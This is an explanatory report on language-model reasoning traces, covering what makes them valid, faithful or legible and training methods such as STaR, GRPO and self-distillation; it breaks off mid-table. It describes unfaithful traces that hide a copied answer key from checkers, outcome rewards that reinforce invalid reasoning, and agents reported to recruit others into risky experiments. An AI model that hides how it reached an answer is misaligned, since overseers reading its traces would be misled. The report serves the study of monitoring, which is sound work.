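# The reliability of a model's reasoning traces for training and checking models

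## What is a reasoning trace, and how can it supervise a model?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. The trace may be two short lines for a school arithmetic problem, but OpenAI says it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words) on harder tasks. Developers first wanted traces because they make answers more accurate. Developers now also train models on traces and read them to judge whether a model reached its answer properly. These uses require different things from a trace, so a trace that works well for one can be useless or misleading for another.

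### Why writing steps down helps

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole output is

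$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Everything a model has already written is input to what it writes next, so a reasoning trace needs no extra mechanism. The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), describes a trace as ordinary text that the model has learned to write before the answer, with marker tokens that let software send the trace to a separate stream.

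A reasoning trace helps because a network can do only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before in a single run. Most current language models are transformers, which send the input through a fixed number of layers once per run. Suppose a puzzle describes twenty swaps of three cups and asks where the ball ends up. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position after the previous one. A model that writes the position down after every swap has only one small operation to do each time. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits serial computation when the model answers at once, while writing *T* intermediate steps raises the limit to *T*. The paper's experiments agree with the theory, since transformers without a trace needed a very large number of layers or failed on three tasks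 that theorists believe to be inherently serial.

How much a trace adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from simple problems that a standard transformer provably cannot solve when it answers immediately, such as checking whether two nodes of a graph are connected. They show that a trace whose length grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a finite-state machine can detect. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a search has to continue until it finds something. A written trace can get longer when a problem is harder, while a single run of the network can't take more steps.

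Even when writing out reasoning steps makes a model more accurate, the steps may not match the computation behind its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that, with suitable training, transformers can solve certain problems by writing a row of dots in place of the steps. The dots describe nothing, but the extra tokens give the network room to work on parts of the problem in parallel.

### Three ways a trace supervises a model

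In training, the teacher is the model that produces the training material, and the student is the model that trains on it. They may be the same model.

The simplest arrangement uses the trace as text to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given example texts. The developer takes a problem *x* and a text *y*, here the teacher's trace followed by its answer, and adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce the loss

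$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss falls as the student gives higher probability to each token of the example. It doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct, so a token in a mistaken step counts as much as a token in a sound one. Any quality control has to happen when the examples are chosen. STaR, an early method of this kind, fine-tunes a model on those of its own traces that end in the right answer.

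An outcome reward makes a similar selection in reinforcement learning. The model samples attempts at a problem, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded attempts, including their traces, more likely. When an automatic checker supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero as an example. Its rules scored the answer and the output format but did not directly score the trace's content.

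Developers can also use traces to train a grader, a second model that learns to predict labels given to a whole trace or to each step. The public dataset PRM800K contains correctness labels for each step of solutions to competition mathematics problems. A grader that scores every step is called a process reward model, and developers can use its scores to train other models or select among their outputs.

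Finally, a person or another model can check a trace for evidence of a mistake or misconduct. Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which read the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that some had recruited others into risky experiments. This kind of supervision informs a decision to accept an output, reject it or look further, and need not involve training.

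### Four properties that come apart

A correct answer is one that matches the reference answer. It is a property of the last line alone.

A trace is valid if its steps follow from the problem and from earlier steps, and lead to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever a subject allows them. Puduppully and colleagues use such checks on iGSM, a set of synthetic school problems. Their program checks that a trace defines each quantity before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity the problem asked for. Reasoning in ordinary prose can rarely be checked this strictly, so claims about validity outside mathematics and code usually rest on someone's judgement.

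A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information from the prompt reaching the answer through the trace. When a trace is unfaithful, the model can go directly from prompt to answer, however plausible the text in between. One way to test for this is to cut the trace short or alter it and measure how much the answer changes, which is called the trace's causal importance. If corrupting a seemingly crucial step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not need that step. A changed answer is weaker evidence that the trace is faithful, because even a trace that is only a row of dots can be essential to the answer without revealing how the model found it.

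Legibility is how well another reader, human or model, can follow a trace and use it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers measure it in different ways. Some ask an AI judge whether a person could follow the text, while others test how well a weak verifier can use it to catch bad responses. Their own measure gives a weaker model longer and longer opening portions of a trace and records how often it can finish the problem. They designed it partly because brevity is a poor guide to legibility, since a trace can consist only of "the answer is 5" and show no work.

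Legibility and faithfulness are different properties, but they can increase together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised an AI judge's legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1.

### One problem, four defective traces

The invented traces below answer this problem: *Lena has 3 boxes of 4 pencils. She buys 5 more. How many pencils does she have?* The answer key gives 17. Each trace lacks one property and has the other three. The last column gives facts about the model that a reader of the trace would not normally know.

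| Missing property | Trace and answer | How the model got there |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5 more boxes makes 8 boxes. 8 × 4 = 32. Answer: 32. | It took "5 more" to mean boxes and did this sum. |
| Validity | 5 × 4 = 20. Take away the 3 boxes: 20 − 3 = 17. Answer: 17. | It really did compute 17 this way. |
| Faithfulness | 3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17. Answer: 17. | The prompt accidentally included the answer key, and the model copied 17 from it. |
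| Legibility | 3·4=C. C+5=11. Answer: 17. | It worked in base 16, where C is twelve and 11 is seventeen. |

The trace that ends in 32 causes problems in training. An outcome reward scores it zero, which discourages sound reasoning, and a developer who keeps only traces with right answers discards it. Without filtering, a student model learns to imitate an answer that doesn't match the key. A grader trained on labels derived from final answers would learn to mark down good steps. The example depends on ambiguous wording, because valid steps from a clear problem cannot lead to a wrong answer when the key is right. Real checkers, however, can also pass invalid steps. The program that Puduppully and colleagues use checks which quantities a step combines but not the operation, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can pass as valid and end with the wrong number.

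An outcome reward gives full marks to the trace that subtracts boxes from pencils. The damage is clearest for a grader trained on this trace, which would see nonsense labelled as good work. A student that imitates the method will also go wrong on new numbers: with 4 boxes of 6 pencils and 2 more, the same method gives 8 instead of 26. How much imitation suffers in practice has to be measured, since Puduppully and colleagues found that students could train on lightly scrambled traces and lose almost no accuracy. The trace is still fairly good evidence about the model, because it shows a checker that the model's method is wrong even though all the arithmetic is correct.

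The copied answer is the opposite case. Its trace is good text to imitate and good material for a grader, since every step is right. But it would mislead a checker, who would conclude that the model can do the sum and would not learn about the leaked key. The trace reads the same as one from a model that did the sum itself, so researchers need tests beyond reading it, such as planting a hint in the prompt and seeing whether the trace mentions it.

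Writing in base 16 doesn't hinder the model that produces the trace, but it can make the trace harder for others to use. A weak checker is likely to report an arithmetic error where there is none, and a person labelling steps for a grader might do the same. A small student model may learn little from the text, although a strong one could learn the notation.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers use "faithful" in at least two senses. It can mean that a trace's steps support its answer, which this report calls validity, or that the text reflects the model's computation. This report uses "faithful" only in the second sense. The distinction matters because a trace can have one property without the other. The pencil trace that subtracts boxes from pencils is faithful but not valid, while the one with the copied answer is valid but not faithful.

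Some definitions combine validity and faithfulness. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports a definition from Barez and colleagues that requires procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that judged faithfulness by whether the intermediate steps were consistent with the final output, which is much closer to validity. It also cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so a percentage of "faithful" traces is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

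### Raw traces and displayed summaries

Commercial products often display a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, customers never see Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the interface omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds GPT-6.2 Astra's raw reasoning text and offers an optional summary. Google returns only summaries of its Gemini models' "thoughts".

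Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, expose the raw text of their reasoning traces. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model, but in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI advises developers to show their own users a summary, because the raw trace may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private.

The summary is a poor substitute for the full trace when an outsider wants to test a closed model. The summariser may omit a step or leave out an error that was in the original, so checking the summary doesn't establish whether the original reasoning was valid. Measuring causal importance is harder still, because the experimenter has to alter the trace itself and let the model continue from it. Prompting for the hidden text isn't dependable either, since several recent Claude models may refuse. Roytburg and colleagues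 left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for this reason and studied twelve open models instead. For now, mostly the developers of closed models can test whether the results hold for those models.

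## How does a model learn from reasoning it wrote itself?

A language model that already solves some problems can produce its own training data by attempting many problems and then training on the traces that reached the right answer. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. Developers first did this with repeated supervised fine-tuning and later with reinforcement learning, which has become a standard way to turn a pretrained model into a strong mathematical reasoner. Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it use existing ones more reliably.

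### STaR

In 2022 a developer who wanted to train a model on reasoning traces usually had to pay people to write them, or build templates for problems whose general solution was already known. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, got by with about ten worked examples and a large set of problems that came with answers but no reasoning. The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". One round works as follows:

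1. The model sees the worked examples followed by a training problem, and writes a trace and an answer. It does this for every problem in the set.
2. A program keeps the traces whose answers match the key.
3. The model tries each failed problem again, this time with the right answer marked in the prompt. If the new trace ends in that answer, the program keeps it too.
4. The developer deletes the hint from those prompts, as if the model had found the answer unaided, and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything the program kept.
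5. The newly trained model writes the traces for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. Each round starts fine-tuning again from the original model to avoid overfitting, which is learning the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new problems.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step "rationalization". One of their prompts asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and offers options such as "mouth", "fruit basket" and "grocery cart". The hinted version marks "grocery cart" as "CORRECT", so the model only has to write reasoning that supports it. Without hints, a problem that the model never solves never enters the training data, and the loop eventually stalls. When the task was addition, the model without hints had to get good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several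 lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Later self-distillation methods also give the teacher information that the student doesn't see.

### Why filtering is a kind of reinforcement learning

Throwing away the failures may look like a crude trick, but it approximates a standard method, the policy gradient. (In reinforcement learning the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the model, which chooses tokens.) Write *x* for a problem, *y* for its right answer and *r* for a trace. The model writes a trace first and then an answer, so its chance of being right is a sum over every trace it could have written:

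$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The dataset contains no *r*, which makes the trace a hidden variable. With an outcome reward, the sum is also the model's expected reward on this problem. To increase it, take its gradient with respect to the parameters θ. The gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r, y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r, \hat y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\right]$$

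The last expression can be read as a training procedure. The model generates a trace and an answer. If the answer is wrong, the indicator 𝟙 is 0 and the sample contributes nothing. If the answer is right, the update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the trace and answer.

STaR takes two shortcuts. It uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, instead of random sampling, and it takes many gradient steps on the same batch of traces. The hinted traces fit the derivation less well because the model wrote them after seeing *y*. They come from the distribution *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), but training treats them as if they came from *p*(*r* | *x*). Zelikman and colleagues leave the exact relationship to future work.

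### What STaR achieved, and where it broke

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five answer options, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
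| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which reached 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, although STaR's final round used only 86.7% of the training questions because the model produced no usable trace for the rest. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they added traces for only 0.5% of the training problems. With STaR, the model was nearly twice as accurate on GSM8K as with answer-only training, but it still failed about nine problems in ten.

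An alternative to hints is to sample more traces at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and consistently got worse models than with STaR without hints. Higher temperatures produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and these traces passed the filter, so the model learned from them. In arithmetic, where each trace should be a column of digit sums and carries, the written work became meaningless and learning stalled.

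The filter has the same weakness on any task where guessing is easy. A random guess passes one time in five on CommonsenseQA, and would pass half the time on yes-or-no questions. The loop also works only if the model starts with some competence. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, did not have enough even for arithmetic.

### TRICE

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, took the sum over hidden traces more literally. Their method, TRICE, maximizes the average logarithm of *p*(*y* | *x*) over the training problems. The gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so a problem the model solves one time in fifty gets fifty times the weight it has under plain expected reward. When STaR's hints fail on a hard problem, that problem drops out of the round, which has roughly the opposite effect.

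Estimating this gradient requires traces drawn from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), the distribution of traces given that the answer is right. TRICE approximates this by storing one trace per problem. At each step, the current model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. Otherwise, the model trains on the stored trace again. A hard problem therefore keeps contributing to training once the model has produced one successful trace for it, either on its own or from a prompt with a hint at the start of training.

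TRICE can also learn from failures, by subtracting a correction term that makes wrong traces less likely. The term's weight grows as the model becomes more accurate. The correction reduces random noise in the gradient without changing its average. Phan and colleagues report that TRICE beat STaR on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and also beat fine-tuning on traces written by people.

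### GRPO: grading attempts against each other

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Unlike STaR, GRPO samples continually from the model being trained and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones.

Sampling traces from the current model and learning from failed traces both seem to help. *DeepSeekMath* compares several methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At first, training on correct traces from the fixed starting model worked about as well as training on correct traces from the current model, but later the current model's traces worked clearly better. GRPO, which also learns from failed traces, did better still. However, the GRPO runs scored traces with a trained reward model, while the methods that kept only correct traces used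 a simple check of the answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of GRPO's gain came from learning from failures.

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of *G* attempts, gives each a reward *r*ᵢ, and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. PPO, an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the expected reward and is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need to train this second network.

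Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out the general case. With *m* right attempts out of *G*, a right attempt gets √((*G* − *m*)/*m*) and a wrong one gets −√(*m*/(*G* − *m*)). For a group of 8 this gives:

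| Right attempts | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The update strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The problem then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, however much computing the attempts used. A group of 8 successes also contributes nothing, but the model has less left to learn from that problem.

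How often this happens depends on the model's success rate *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$q = 1 - (1 - p)^G - p^G$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of learning anything from a group of 8 attempts, and if it never solves the problem, the chance is zero. It therefore learns least from the hardest problems, even though those would extend its abilities the most.

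Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems on which almost all attempts had the same result, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Some researchers propose dropping the division. In the example above, a single success in 8 attempts would then get +0.875 instead of +2.65, and a success in an evenly split group would get +0.5 instead of +1. This would weaken the signal from hard problems with one or two successes, which may be the most valuable one available.

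The complete objective adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

*y*ᵢ is a whole attempt, π_θ is the model in training, and π_old is the version that wrote the attempts. The ratio ρᵢ measures how far the attempt's probability has moved since it was written, and the clipping removes the incentive to move it much further in one step. The last term penalizes drift from a reference version of the model. At the first update ρᵢ is 1, so the reward part of the gradient is the average of *A*ᵢ ∇ log π_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*). This is the STaR expression with the advantage in place of the 0-or-1 indicator.

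With an outcome reward, all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. A mistaken step in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that corrected it, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the trace reflects how the model found the answer. GRPO may still handle lucky guesses better than STaR did. If a guessing strategy succeeds one time in five, GRPO also penalizes the four failures. That may be one reason why RLVR works at sampling temperatures where STaR failed.

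The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on example traces. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, sampled at temperature 1, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer, although training did not reward length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The traces also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

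### Are the solutions new?

DeepSeek presents these results as a model developing advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. They base this on pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled attempts solves. Pass@1 is average accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all when given many attempts.

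Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* would all be wrong.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its pass@k. Suppose a base model (the pretrained model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average accuracy, or pass@1, rises from 10.5% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model would almost always solve A at least once and would solve B at least once about 92% of the time, so pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

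Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them, usually when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. In a longer training run on olympiad-level problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a milder version, in which GRPO improved the accuracy of majority votes among many attempts but left pass@k unchanged.

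The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model had missed. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching right answers by luck, which is possible on AIME because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and the model gets hundreds of attempts. They read the traces behind the right answers to the hardest problems, those with success rates under 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The AIME sample was much smaller, with correct traces for 5 of 6 problems from the base model, leaving out one unclear case,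 and 4 of 6 from the trained model. Programming is a cleaner test, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and there the curves crossed in the same way.

The third piece of evidence is weaker. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had no higher perplexity than the base model's own typical output, which suggests that the base model could have written them. But the test covered only two problems, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide a few that the base model would rarely have produced.

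The narrowing isn't universal, either. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on held-out problems. All six algorithms produced large gains at one attempt, but none produced a substantial gain at 256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger teacher's traces stayed clearly above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

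The likely explanation is that the policy gradient can only reinforce text that the model samples, and the model samples what pretraining made probable. A new approach would have to arise by chance, and most chance departures from familiar text are gibberish that earns no reward. Programs that learned Go or Atari games by reinforcement learning had far fewer possible actions at each point, so they could find new strategies by chance more easily.

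### A reply from curriculum training

Cai and colleagues accept most of this diagnosis but reject the idea that reinforcement learning must stay inside the base model's limits. They attribute that limit to groups in which every attempt fails. Their method, published in June 2026, first gives the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorts the problems by how soon a right answer appears. A stronger teacher then writes traces for a few problems at or just beyond the model's limit. The model trains briefly on these traces, then with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five open models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average, whereas after ordinary RLVR it was 0.5 points lower.

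The change shows up in individual problems too. Across all five models, the base versions had 538 failures at 256 attempts. Curriculum training turned 226 of these into successes but also turned 38 successes into failures, so the total fell only to 350.

This is good evidence that a little outside help makes a large difference, since each round used only 20 to 43 teacher-written traces. It is much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from its own reasoning, because a teacher supplied the missing solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that teachers can supply what RLVR does not. The results for one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, also differed from the averages. Ordinary RLVR raised its pass@256 on all three benchmarks and beat the curriculum on two of them.

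### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Pass@k measures only whether a model produces a right answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the generated text to find where training makes a difference. They took Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, trained a copy of it with GRPO, and tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed how the untrained model generates text to see how much of that gain they could recover.

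The first experiment tested whether training merely sharpens the base model's preferences. Power sampling does this without training by sampling responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, which makes likely responses much more likely. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, it raised the base model's score from 71.10% to 73.45%, while GRPO reached 84.37%. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely next token. Simple sharpening therefore can't explain most of the effect of training, at least at this setting and with responses limited to 8,192 tokens.

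The second experiment ran both models on the same text as it was generated. At each position, the program compared each model's most likely next token. It sampled from the base model if the two tokens matched and used the trained model's most likely token if they differed. They differed at only about 4% of positions, yet pass@1 reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one pair from a different family.

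Changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect, because one early change can redirect everything after it. Responses with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

The trained model habitually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and the first borrowed token was always "Alright". So Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with that one word and gave it no further help. Pass@1 rose to 13.23%, which recovered 35% of the gain. A single word probably can't teach mathematics, so this part of the gain seems to come from steering the model toward a better way of working that it already had. But the cue was fragile, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

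More than half of the gain came later in the text, where borrowing after the same opening word added another 5.2 points. Substituting the *base* model's own most likely token at these positions gave only 14.74%, so the choice of token mattered. In a sample of successful responses, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words, and around 2% were opening or pausing words. The trained model uses "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut accuracy to 4.48%. When the response also began with "Alright", a similar rule cut it to 0.26%.

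The base model's uncertainty predicts well where it and the trained model diverge. A simple classifier given only the base model's probabilities could identify the positions of greatest divergence with high accuracy. Determining what to write at those positions is harder, and the trained model was the source of that information.

Zhang and colleagues also drew hundreds of attempts per problem from each system:

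| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% |
| Trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% |

(These come from a separate run, so the pass@1 figures differ slightly from those above.) The first two rows reproduce what Yue and colleagues saw, as the trained model's lead is gone by 256 attempts. The third row complicates their account, because borrowing kept nearly all of the accuracy and solved 6.1 percentage points more of the problems than the trained model at 256 attempts (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Using the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest gave the same pass@1 but solved only 61.45% of the problems at 256 attempts, so the benefit came from combining the two models within a response.

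One plausible reason is how varied the responses are. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2, and the combination 9.7. Whatever the cause, the gain in accuracy and the loss of coverage seem to be separable. Training taught the model some useful choices but also made its output more uniform, and a decoder can keep those choices while recovering some of the variety.

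The third row doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new solutions. The combined system beat the *base* model by 5.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The comparison also counts attempts rather than computation, and the combined system has to run two models for every token. A model that fails within 256 attempts might still find the solution with more.

The same experiments cast some doubt on how well pass@256 measures a model's limits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68.33% of the 120 AIME problems within 256 attempts. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3-8B starting model solved 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems with the same number of attempts. The problem sets aren't identical, but the gap is too large for difficulty alone to explain. Differences in model version, prompt or length limit may explain it. If so, part of an apparent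 gain in reasoning could come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

### Small models and open problems

These tests of what RLVR adds used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest systems of 2026 have done things that no one has seen such models do. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December an internal Anthropic model constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month.

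Those arguments were not in any training set, so models can produce reasoning that no person had written down. But the companies haven't published how they trained these models, and outsiders can't sample from the base models. The ability might come from reinforcement learning on a far larger scale, better pretraining, long searches when the model is used, or some mixture of these. The small-model experiments don't rule out that larger-scale reinforcement learning is the explanation. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually enable a model to solve problems its base model can't.

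The phrase "already in the base model" also needs care at this level. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle write any proof, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed after an astronomical number of attempts. Their claim covers only practical numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. If a frontier lab ran its base model on the local smoothing conjecture and got no proof within any practical number of attempts, then by their standard the later stages of training, or the search built on top of them, would have added something new.

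## Can a model be its own teacher?

A model learns nothing from an outcome reward on a problem it never solves, even when the training set contains a full worked solution. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model reads that solution and then corrects the model's own attempt token by token. The first results matched reinforcement learning with a fraction of the compute, but audits in late 2026 found that much of the benefit remains when the copy never sees the solution. Other methods use no answer key and reward a model for agreeing with itself. These can follow real labels closely for a while, but some then collapse.

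### A teacher that has seen the solution

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. The student sees only the problem *x* and writes an attempt *ŷ*.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees the problem and a worked solution *y*\*. It writes nothing. A program feeds it the student's attempt and records, at every position, the probability it gives to each possible next token.
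3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.

The method is on-policy because the attempt comes from the model in training, and the worked solution is the teacher's privileged information. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

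The KL divergence adds up *q* log(*q*/*p*) over the vocabulary, where *q* is the teacher's probability for a token and *p* the student's. It is zero when the two distributions match.

Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of 3*x*² + 2*x* − 5 at *x* = 2, and the student has correctly written "f′(x) = 6x + 2, so f′(2) =". With invented probabilities, and with all other tokens treated as one, the next position might look like this:

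| Next token | Student *p* | Teacher *q* | *q* log(*q*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

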